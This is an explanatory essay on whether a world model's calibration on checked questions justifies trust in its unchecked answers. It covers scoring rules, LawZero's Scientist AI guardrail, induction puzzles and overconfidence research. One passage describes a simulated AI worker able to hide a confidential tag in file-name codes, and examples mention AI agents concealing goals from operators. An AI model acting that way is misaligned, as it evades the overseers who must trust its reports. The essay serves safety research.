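# Whether calibration on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones in AI world models

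## Calibration and the questions that cannot be checked

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the claims turn out to be true. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% are true. Meteorologists have graded their forecasts in roughly this way for decades, and researchers now do the same with AI systems. These include world models, which represent how the world works and can give a probability for a claim about it.

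A world model can assign a probability to any claim, but researchers can measure its calibration only on claims whose truth someone establishes. A question is checkable if its answer is known, or will become known, well enough to score a prediction, and it resolves when the answer becomes known that well. It is uncheckable if the people relying on the prediction won't learn the answer in time, or ever. Some proposals for making AI safe depend heavily on predictions about uncheckable questions.

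### Measuring calibration

Suppose three forecasters each give the chance of rain on the same ten days. A weather front is approaching on five of the days, and it rains on four of those. There is no front on the other five, and it rains on two of those.

| Forecaster | Days with a front (rain on 4 of 5) | Days without (rain on 2 of 5) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 |
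| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 95% | 20% | 0.175 | 0.231 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group of forecasts weighted by its size. Forecaster C said 95% where the frequency was 80%, a gap of 0.15, and 20% where it was 40%, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the days, so the error is 0.175. Forecaster A has no gap in either group. B has no gap either, despite saying 60% every day, because it rained on six of the ten days. Real predictors output values like 0.79 and 0.83 rather than round numbers, so researchers usually sort forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast with the observed frequency in each bin. Errors in opposite directions within a bin can then cancel, which makes the measured error too low.

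Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to try to settle a long dispute over how to grade forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Forecaster A's four rainy days with a front add 0.2² = 0.04 each, and the dry one adds 0.8² = 0.64. The days without a front add 2 × 0.36 and 3 × 0.16. The total is 2.00, so the average over ten days is 0.20.

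C is badly calibrated but still gets a better Brier score than B. The Brier score rewards telling wet days from dry ones as well as getting the percentages right, and B did not distinguish between the days. Low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is good. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a predictor reporting the overall base rate for every case is calibrated but gives no information about any individual case.

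The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They count higher scores as better, so the Brier score needs a minus sign to fit their definition. If the chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which rearranges to (q−p)² + p(1−p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest only when q equals p.

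Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute, unsquared difference between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%. A system trained on it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

All of these calculations require the outcomes. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof that nothing else can replace them in general. Suppose one predictor has no calibration error and another's probabilities are all off by a fixed amount. Without outcomes, an examiner has only the questions, the stated probabilities and perhaps some signals from inside the model, and these could be identical for the two predictors. Any procedure that uses only this information gives both the same verdict, so it is wrong about at least one. This is a worst-case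 result. An examiner who has grounds to rule out certain patterns of error in advance can do better, but the verdict then depends on those grounds, which need defending.

### Calibrated on what?

A single forecast can't be judged as calibrated or not, because calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the forecast events happen, and that frequency can only be measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the true chance could have been 60%, 80% or 99%.

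Dai and colleagues got around this by writing rules for three simulated settings. They generated short memos that disclose some of the relevant facts, then computed the exact probability of the outcome given each memo, a figure nobody has outside a simulation. They can then compare a language model's answer with the exact probability in each case, for example 70% with 76.5%.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it can change with the set someone chooses. Forecaster B's calibration error is zero over all ten days, but B is 20 points too low on days with a front and 20 points too high on days without one. A farmer who consults the forecast only when a front is coming gets a number that is 20 points too low every time, despite B's perfect overall calibration. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions the model was calibrated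 on.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires stated probabilities to match frequencies within every group on a chosen list, such as each type of weather or each medical specialty. B would have failed it. But testing for multicalibration requires known answers from every group, so it can't be tested on a group of questions nobody can check.

Test sets also have to be large to measure calibration. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest calibration error a researcher could distinguish from noise is about 0.028, nearly five times the corresponding figure for accuracy. Miscalibration is even harder to detect when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, Wang's bound implies that detecting a miscalibration as large as the error rate itself takes on the order of a hundred checked cases.

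### Why a question may be uncheckable

The reasons differ, and the difference matters, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some questions can be checked only after the answer is needed. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the sample query is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the sample answer is 0.05. Anyone will be able to score that forecast on 2 January 2030, but that is too late for someone who must act on it in 2026. This is probably the mildest kind of uncheckable question, since many similar forecasts have already resolved.

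Other answers exist or could be found, but nobody does the work required. *UQ* (2025) tested language models on questions that people had asked and nobody had solved. For 144 of the questions, a model produced an answer that passed automated screening. The researchers then sought verdicts from domain experts or the people who had posed the questions. They obtained verdicts on 91 answers, and ten were accepted as correct. Each of the 53 without verdicts is either right or wrong, but finding out which may take about as much skilled work as solving the problem.

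Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, or whether a bridge would have held if engineers had not closed it. Waiting does not help answer them, and spending money does not help with an individual case, because the event never took place. Experiments on similar cases can give a frequency, as a drug trial does with its control group. For many counterfactuals this is the only possible check, and it requires leaving some patients untreated or some bridges open.

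Other questions concern latent variables, which nobody observes directly and which have to be inferred from their effects. Intentions are the standard example. In one simulated setting in *ProbabilityBench*, an AI worker files reports under file names containing a 16-letter code it makes up. Other AI agents can see the file names, so the worker could use the code to smuggle out a confidential tag. In one memo, the code looks like an ordinary jumble of letters, and the exact probability that it hides the tag is 76.5%. Dai and colleagues know this because they wrote the simulation's rules. An auditor of a real system would have only the code and perhaps a confession or a denial, which would be further evidence about the intention but not a direct observation of it.

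Finally, some questions may have no determinate answer. "Red is the best color" looks like a claim but is arguably just an expression of taste. Philosophers have not settled whether moral claims are true or false. Vague words cause the same problem. Whether an event counted as "serious harm" may depend on where one draws the line, and there may be no fact about where the line is. If a claim is neither true nor false, more evidence cannot settle it, and there is no frequency for a probability to match.

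A question can fall under more than one of these headings. "Would this employee have leaked the file if given access?" is counterfactual and concerns an intention, and it may also be vague, depending on what counts as a leak.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI proposal makes these questions pressing. It comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, may come to pursue goals their makers never intended. They propose building a system with no goals that estimates the probability that statements are true.

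Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement, possibly with some context, and returns a probability. The predictor is trained on much the same text as an ordinary language model, but most sentences enter the data as records that a particular author made a claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, proved theorems and the like enter as plain facts. Whether an author's claim is true becomes a latent variable, and training pushes the predictor towards whatever combination of hidden facts best explains who said what. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a claim after updating prior beliefs on all the data. For example, the many written claims that the Earth is flat should count mainly as evidence about the people who wrote them.

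Bengio and colleagues foresaw three main uses: speeding up science, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and serving as a guardrail. A guardrail is a predictor that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more formal version and applies the same test to the predictor's own answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of resulting harm and withholds the predictor's estimate from the user.

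The system is still being built. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

Most of the questions people would want such a system to answer can't be checked. Bengio made this point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He said there is no ground truth for most of the topics on which people would like predictions, and his first example was what people actually want. Scientific hypotheses are often about latent causes, or are slow and expensive to test. Safety research on advanced AI depends on working out what a system is trying to do. The guardrail also produces counterfactuals when it works as intended, because the consequences of a blocked action never occur, so nobody will ever learn whether 30% was a good estimate in the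 toxin case.

The designers are aware of at least part of this. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the accurate evaluation of counterfactuals an open problem, though it means counterfactuals about how the predictor's own answers affect events. Bengio and colleagues restrict their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value. For these claims, they argue formally that training towards the posterior works for both the observed and the unobserved.

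Simulation removes the difficulty of checking estimates, which matters when interpreting its results. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) ran guardrails of this kind over 10,000 episodes of a simple choice game in which a bad action could kill the agent. The researchers set the true probability of harm themselves, so they could compare estimates with it. A guardrail that used the posterior probability of harm prevented every death when its threshold was strict enough, but the agent died often when the threshold was looser.

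### A change to the power grid

Suppose an AI agent maintains the control software of a regional power grid and proposes a change to it. Before the change goes in, a guardrail estimates the probability that it will cause a serious outage, and blocks the change if the estimate is above 1%.

Suppose the estimated chance of an outage is 0.4%. The operators make the change and add the result, outage or no outage, to the guardrail's record. That record builds up slowly. If changes like this one cause an outage 1% of the time, a hundred of them have about a 37% chance of causing none. If the true rate is 2%, double the limit, that chance is still about 13%.

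Now suppose the estimate is 3%. The guardrail blocks the change, so there is no outcome to record. The true chance may have been 3%, but it could also have been 40%, in which case the block averted a large risk, or one in a million, in which case it stopped a useful repair. The grid would look the same the next morning. The operators would still like to know the true chance, because they have to decide whether to override the block, pay for a test on a replica of the grid, or move the threshold, and the 3% is what they have to go on. They may also want to ask whether the agent meant to cause an outage, which is a question about a latent variable, or whether a twenty-minute blackout in one suburb would have been "serious", which may not have an answer.

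The 3% does have a definite meaning, even though nobody observes the outcome. Imagine that the operators had let through every change the guardrail ever rated at 3%. If the guardrail is calibrated on blocked changes, about three in a hundred of them would have caused a serious outage. Its record cannot show this directly, and the gap is awkward in a particular way: every change on the record had an estimate of 1% or less, and every blocked change had a higher one. (What statistics can recover from a record with that shape is a problem in its own right.)

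The same question arises for any world model and any claim that has a definite truth value. Suppose that, of the checked claims to which the model gives probability q, about a fraction q are true. What assumptions and further evidence would justify concluding that this also holds, and how closely, for claims that nobody will check?

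## Why a good track record does not by itself vouch for unchecked answers

Suppose people have checked 10,000 of a world model's answers. The model gave every one of these claims a probability of 80%, and 8,000 of them were true. (A real record would contain many different probabilities, but one is enough to show the problem.) Here are three hypotheses about the model:

- Hypothesis A: the model is calibrated on every question.
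- Hypothesis B: the model is calibrated on the questions that people check. Among the rest, only 50% of the claims it puts at 80% are true.
- Hypothesis C: the model is overconfident everywhere, and 70% of the claims it puts at 80% are true.

B is a case of selective miscalibration, which means being calibrated on the questions that people check and miscalibrated on those they don't.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the record equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the claims are independent, the record has probability 0.8⁸⁰⁰⁰ × 0.2²⁰⁰⁰ under A and 0.7⁸⁰⁰⁰ × 0.3²⁰⁰⁰ under C. The probability under C is smaller by a factor of more than 10¹¹¹, which effectively rules C out. The probability under B is the same as under A, because A and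 B disagree only about claims that are not in the record, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Someone who gave A and B even odds at the start should still give them even odds after 10,000 checked answers, and checking more claims of the same kind would not change that.

A good record can still greatly raise an observer's confidence in A. An observer who began with 10% on A, 10% on B and 80% on C ends with about 50% on A. A can't rise above 50%, because that was its share of the combined starting probability of A and B. This observer should therefore give an unchecked claim that the model rates at 80% a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%, and further checking of the same kind will not change that figure.

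A coin puzzle in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) has the same structure. The coin is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, and it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tossing it enough times will reveal which way it is biased, but never its denomination. An observer who knew that the mint biases its quarters towards heads could learn something about the denomination from the tosses, but would have to learn that fact about the mint from another source.

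### Hume and Goodman

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, presents the problem as a dilemma. A deductive justification fails because the observed cases don't logically imply anything about the others. An inductive justification would be that such inferences have usually succeeded, but this relies on the same kind of inference it is meant to justify.

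Delaying the scoring of a model's answers would not remove this problem. If a laboratory left 1,000 answers unscored for a year, then scored them and found the model calibrated, it would learn something useful about questions that it can eventually score. But it would still have to infer from those scored answers whether the model is calibrated on questions that nobody will ever score.

Hume's problem affects every induction, including the expectation that bread will be nourishing tomorrow, so it gives no reason to trust a world model less than bread. In Nelson Goodman's more specific puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they seem to give equal support to "all emeralds are grue", which implies that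 emeralds not examined before T are blue.

A forecaster could be selectively miscalibrated, meaning calibrated on the answers that are checked but not on the rest. Every good result on its record fits this description as well as it fits calibration on all answers. A rule that simply projects observed patterns onto new cases would therefore support both the conclusion that the unchecked answers are calibrated and the conclusion that they are not.

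Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so "green" could seem just as artificial to them. The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to separate "green" from "grue" by saying that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. Norton replies that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists find out what the kinds are from their current theories. If so, we can rule out grue emeralds because we know that an emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, which doesn't change when someone looks at it.

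A good record on checked cases is less reassuring for a learned system than for a stone. If developers trained a model on answers they could check, or selected it because it did well on them, those answers shaped the model in a way that uncheckable ones did not. Whether this difference affects the model's other answers is an empirical question that the definition of calibration can't settle.

### Which past questions count as similar

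An obvious response is to look at how the model did on similar questions. Suppose it gives 80% to the claim that an AI agent deliberately hid a file from its operators. An imaginary breakdown of its record might look like this:

| Checked claims the model put at 80% | Number | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 80% |
| About computer systems | 1,200 | 84% |
| About someone's intentions | 150 | 66% |
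| About an AI agent's intentions | 9 | 4 of 9 |

The new claim belongs to all four classes, and the answer depends on which one is used. This is the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach discussed it as a difficulty for defining probability as frequency, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also arises for other accounts of probability. The cases in a narrower class resemble the claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the claim itself. One proposal for forecasting rain was to use the frequency of rain across all days that are identical in every relevant respect. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), doubted that such a selection means anything in practice or that forecasters would agree on it.

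Another problem is that the table contains only claims that somebody checked, so every row differs from a claim that nobody can check in the one respect at issue. The last row, for example, covers nine agents whose intentions an investigation was able to establish. Agents that hide their intentions well may seldom appear in such a row, however finely one divides it.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making predictions about many individuals at once helps to reduce the problem, and that purely statistical tools can minimise it efficiently, though they cannot solve it for a single case. But a tool that compares predictions with outcomes cannot be used where there are no outcomes.

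### A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration

A theorem of Dawid's seems at first to support the idea that a good enough reasoner would be calibrated on everything just because it reasons correctly.

Dawid's forecaster gives a probability each day for an event the next day, such as rain, and then learns whether it happened. These probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and they change only by Bayesian updating. An examiner then selects test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "days after a dry day" or "days when the forecast was near 30%". Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency on the selected days shrinking to zero if the test goes on forever.

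In the proof, let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the forecast. Since q is the forecaster's expected value for Y given everything known so far, the forecaster expects the error, Y − q, to average zero on each day, whatever has happened before. Under the forecaster's probabilities, the errors therefore have no tendency to build up in one direction, and their average over n test days shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n.

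Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes the forecaster's opinion of itself rather than its actual performance. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent but is likely to be wrong within days.

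Dawid found his theorem troubling. If a coherent forecaster states a median temperature for each day, and 80% of the temperatures over many days turn out higher, the forecaster has to dismiss this as chance, because correcting the forecasts in response would break coherence. Dawid wrote that his confidence in coherence as a universal theory was "shaken". He thought people should treat their own probabilities like an outside statistical system, using them until they fail and then revising them. His later *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits forecasters who fail it but shows little about those who pass.

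Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. For any forecaster, he described a world in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. For instance, it rains with probability 80% when the forecaster gives 30%, and with probability 20% when the forecaster gives 80%.

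*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) goes further, showing that every forecasting system fails to become calibrated on "typical" infinite sequences, in a technical sense from topology. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding runs of days to a weather record. On each of her turns, the second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. She stops once the average error is at least a quarter on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones. She can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. Yet every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it would fail.

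Typical in this sense does not mean likely. The second player sees each forecast before choosing the weather, and nobody thinks real weather behaves like that. Dawid's defence, as Belot reports it, was that any computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences that defeat all computable forecasters. But this defence relies on the forecasters' own probabilities, which are what is in question. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, has a better reply to Belot's related argument about convergence to the truth. He argues that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who give up countable additivity (the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities), because they can doubt that they will converge.

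In the standard theory, a forecaster is certain of its long-run calibration because it is coherent. It has this certainty before making its first forecast, and a hopeless forecaster is as certain as a good one. A world model's high confidence in its own calibration would therefore be poor evidence that it is calibrated. None of this shows that actual forecasters are badly calibrated.

The theorem also requires that the forecaster learn each outcome before making the next forecast, a condition that matters a great deal for unchecked questions. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens without this feedback. For exchangeable events, meaning events whose order makes no difference to the assessor's probabilities, a coherent assessor who gets no feedback expects to be well calibrated if and only if the assessor regards the events as independent.

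For example, suppose an assessor considers 100 AI systems with the same design and gives each a 30% chance of concealing a certain goal. The assessor thinks the design determines whether a system conceals the goal, so there is a 30% chance that all 100 do and a 70% chance that none does. The forecasts are coherent, but the assessor knows in advance that the true share will be 0% or 100%, not 30%. Feedback on the first system would correct the other 99 forecasts, but without any feedback all 100 stay at 30%. The forecasts could still match the frequencies over many unrelated groups of systems, but that is little help to someone who has to decide about this group.

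### When a source vouches for itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a track record from a large sample of perceptual beliefs. For example, someone believed on the basis of sight that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one. But somebody had to look to find out whether there was a goldfinch, so anyone who accepts the argument's premises is already relying on perception. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion that perception is reliable doesn't appear among the premises.

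The checked part of a world model's record need not be circular, because a rain gauge does not depend on the model. The reasoning becomes circular when people use the model to vouch for its own unchecked answers. If they asked it how likely it is to be calibrated on uncheckable questions and got 95%, that figure would itself be an answer to an uncheckable question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

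Circularity can also be harder to notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's gas gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", believes from that alone that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After repeating this many times, she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable, though a gauge stuck on "full" would have given her the same perfect record. Vogel calls this bootstrapping and considers it illegitimate.

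An auditor could make Roxanne's mistake with a world model. Suppose the auditor takes 500 unchecked claims, each of which the model put at 80%, and uses the model to estimate how many are true. If the model's probabilities are coherent, the estimate will be 400 even if only 40 are true, so the calibration error will appear to be zero.

Alston thinks an epistemically circular argument can still be useful. Suppose a certain visual experience is enough to justify a belief about what is outside the window, as long as there is no reason for doubt. Then people can be justified in believing the premises of a track-record argument before they have any view on whether perception is reliable, and can then infer that it is. But such an argument can't persuade someone who really doubts the source. Alston also conceded, in later work quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a crystal-ball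 gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way.

Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source, fits this defence. On the simplest version, the believer doesn't have to know that the source is reliable. If the model is reliable on unchecked questions, people are justified in believing its answers to them without further argument. Vogel and Richard Fumerton take cases like Roxanne's as grounds for rejecting reliabilism, because it makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get. But even if reliabilism is correct, it does little to help the power grid operators in the earlier example. They would be justified in trusting the guardrail's estimates for blocked changes if hypothesis A is true but not if B is, and they are trying to find out which is true.

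Reliabilists also have to decide what counts as one source, which is very close to the reference class problem. Alston notes that the same belief about a tree might come from a way of recognising trees by sight, a way of recognising nearby trees, or a way of recognising physical surroundings in general, and that these may differ in reliability. Similarly, an AI's answer might be attributed to "the world model", "the world model on questions about intentions" or "the world model on questions nobody will check", and these may also differ in reliability.

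### Explanation and simplicity

Another reply is that hypothesis A explains the record better. Ten thousand well-calibrated answers would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the model had a good general method for weighing evidence, and such a method should also work on questions that nobody checks. Scientists argue this way too. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen different methods gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, which fixes the size of atoms. As Norton recounts, this agreement would have been astonishing if atoms did not exist.

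The track record is too good to be luck, but it is exactly as probable under B as under A. In Deborah Mayo's account, which Norton also discusses, a test is severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. Checking 10,000 answers is a severe test of the claim that the model is calibrated on checkable questions, but it doesn't test A against B, because a model that fits B would pass just as easily.

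A's greater unity can be a sensible reason to prefer it as an explanation for some systems, but this depends on how the model came to do well. If its developers kept adjusting it until its checked answers were calibrated, the adjustment explains the record, and there is no need to assume a good general method. Norton also argues that notions of explanation are too varied and vague to support a universal rule of inference.

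A simplicity prior might seem to offer a more exact way of favouring A. It gives less probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe, and B looks like A with an exception added. In one common version, each extra binary digit of description halves the prior probability. If the exception takes ten digits, the prior odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. The track record does not change those odds, so the observer ends up almost certain that the model is calibrated everywhere.

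Favoring A because it is simpler has two problems. Goodman's puzzle shows that the length of a description depends on the language, and Norton finds simplicity too elusive to serve as a universal principle. The second, more practical problem is that B is one of many similar hypotheses. A model could be overconfident on unchecked questions by 5 points or by 30, or underconfident, or wrong only about intentions, or only about events after 2030. If there are 1,024 such hypotheses and each takes ten more binary digits to describe than A, together they have as much prior probability as A, and the odds are even again.

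B may also not be the more complicated hypothesis about a learned system. Calibration on every question is a demanding property, and training on checked answers constrains a model's other answers only indirectly. Whether the simplest model that fits the checked answers also gets the others right depends on the training method and the questions. Anyone who adopts a simplicity prior in favour of A assumes that it does before investigating. The resulting odds of 1,024 to 1 would then come entirely from the choice of prior, not from the 10,000 checked answers.

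### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule that separates good inductions from bad ones. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists accept the first after measuring a few samples, but nobody should accept the second. This is because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that justifies an induction its material postulate, and holds that every good induction depends on one.

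On this account, a track record can support trust in unchecked answers if the right local fact holds. That depends on whether a world model's answers are alike in the relevant way, as samples of bismuth are in their melting point, or varied, as samples of wax are. The answers might come from several different processes, such as recalling a fact from the training text, calculating, and guessing what a typical author would write. If people mostly check answers from one process and rely on answers from another, the record covers the wrong process. Norton notes that even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in different forms with different melting points. One model might likewise have more than one way of answering.

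One objection is that a material postulate is also a generalisation. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, so Hume's question seems to apply to that induction too. Norton accepts that each such fact rests on others. He argues that tracing them back is an ordinary part of science and that nobody has shown that the chain ends badly, though he leaves open how it does end. This may not satisfy someone who wants an answer to Hume, but it is the most useful reply in practice because it turns a general worry about induction into a specific claim that people can investigate. Norton describes this as moving the risk from the form of the inference to a fact. Chemists became much better at such inductions once they had learned which substances were elements.

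### The premise that an extrapolation needs

For a world model, the missing fact is that being checked makes little difference to how often its claims are true. Take all the claims to which the model gives probability q, and let f be the share that are true among those people check and g the share among those they don't. The record gives an estimate of f. To learn anything about g, one needs a limit on the difference between them:

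|g − q| ≤ |f − q| + |g − f|

The calibration gap on unchecked claims is at most the gap on checked claims plus the difference between f and g. With 10,000 independent checked claims at 80%, the sampling error in f is less than one percentage point about 95% of the time. If there were also good reason to think that f and g differ by at most 5 points, the model's 80% would be within about 6 points of the truth on unchecked claims. Checking another million claims would slightly reduce the sampling error but would not change the difference between f and g.

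Evidence about the second term has to come from outside the record. It could be evidence that the same mechanism produces both checked and unchecked answers and works equally well on both, or knowledge of how people chose which claims to check. A premise covering all models and all questions would be very hard to defend, and most users don't need one that broad. The grid operators, for instance, need a premise that covers only proposed changes to one control system.

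The operators need a stronger premise, though, because the guardrail's record stops at estimates of 1%. For changes rated at 3%, there is no f to compare with g. The operators would have to argue that whatever makes the guardrail accurate at 0.4% also makes it accurate at 3%.

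## How confidence follows difficulty in people and language models

Claims that a model considers equally likely may be true less often on unchecked questions than on checked ones, possibly because the unchecked questions are harder. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and researchers have found the same pattern in language models. If the questions that nobody can check are harder, a model that is well calibrated on checked questions may still be very overconfident on the others.

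Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 65% of the questions right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

### Experiments with people

In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They then give the probability that they chose correctly, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on questions that fewer than about 75% of them got right, and underconfident on easier ones.

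*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes an experiment in which 50 psychology graduate students took a test. The researchers divided the students into better and worse scorers and the questions into easy and hard. The better scorers were clearly underconfident on the easy questions, and the worse scorers were clearly overconfident on the hard ones. In the other two combinations, average confidence nearly matched accuracy. The better scorers, for instance, got 69% of the hard questions right and were 71% confident on average. To check whether the pattern came from mixing hard and easy questions in one test, the researchers gave separate hard and easy tests to two new groups and got almost the same result.

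Across 16 of these experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two averages had a correlation of 0.91, so people did lower their confidence on harder questions, but not by enough. On the hardest tasks, people had to say whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia, or whether a share price would rise over three weeks. They did about as well as chance and showed no sign of calibration.

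Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology questions and general ones, and they were no better calibrated in their own field. Knowing a subject seemed to improve calibration only by making the questions easier.

### Trick questions and noise

Psychologists first attributed the pattern to a bias in thinking, such as searching memory for evidence that supports the answer already chosen. In the 1990s, researchers proposed two competing explanations.

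Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting attributed apparent overconfidence to the choice of questions. People often answer by rules of thumb that work well in everyday life, and their confidence roughly reflects how often those rules work. But quiz writers favor surprising facts. Many people asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia will wrongly choose Ireland. A quiz with too many such questions makes people look overconfident even if their confidence would suit an ordinary mix. Representative sampling avoids this by drawing questions at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

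The second explanation was random error. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noticed that two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. People appeared underconfident in studies that sorted judgements by objective probability, and overconfident in studies that sorted them by the probability people stated. Random error can produce both results. Suppose a person's private judgements are perfectly calibrated, but the numbers she reports are sometimes ten points too high and sometimes ten points too low. The claims she reports as certain will include some that she privately put at 90%, so fewer than 100% of them will be true.

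Random errors in reported confidence are also enough on their own to make a person overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If she is guessing between two answers, she can't report less than 50%, so errors push her average confidence above 50%. If she knows every answer, she can't report more than 100%, so errors pull the average below 100%.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) tested these explanations against 130 sets of results from two-answer quizzes. Average confidence was 73% whether or not the questions were a random sample. Accuracy was 72% in the 35 sets that used random samples and 64% in the other 95, so people were overconfident by 1 percentage point with random samples and by 9 without them.

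Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had objected that representative questions might be easier. In Gigerenzer's study, people got 72% of the randomly drawn city questions right, but only 53% of the general-knowledge ones. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared only question sets with matching accuracy, which averaged 65%. Overconfidence was 5 points with representative questions and 10 points with the others, so question selection seems to explain only part of the effect.

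They also pointed out a flaw in the usual way of measuring the effect. Suppose two groups are both 75% confident and would both get 75% right in the long run. If one group happens to score 80% and the other 70%, the first looks underconfident and the second overconfident. The usual method uses these scores both to rank the groups by difficulty and to calculate their overconfidence. Using half of the questions for each purpose corrects this. In their own data from representative questions, overconfidence originally rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After corrections for this flaw and for the ends of the scale, it rose by 2.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

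This is good evidence that noise and question selection account for much of the classic effect, at least in two-answer quizzes. Juslin and colleagues admit that the combined corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Harvey (1997) objected that those who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists set out to explain, and judged that no single theory was adequate.

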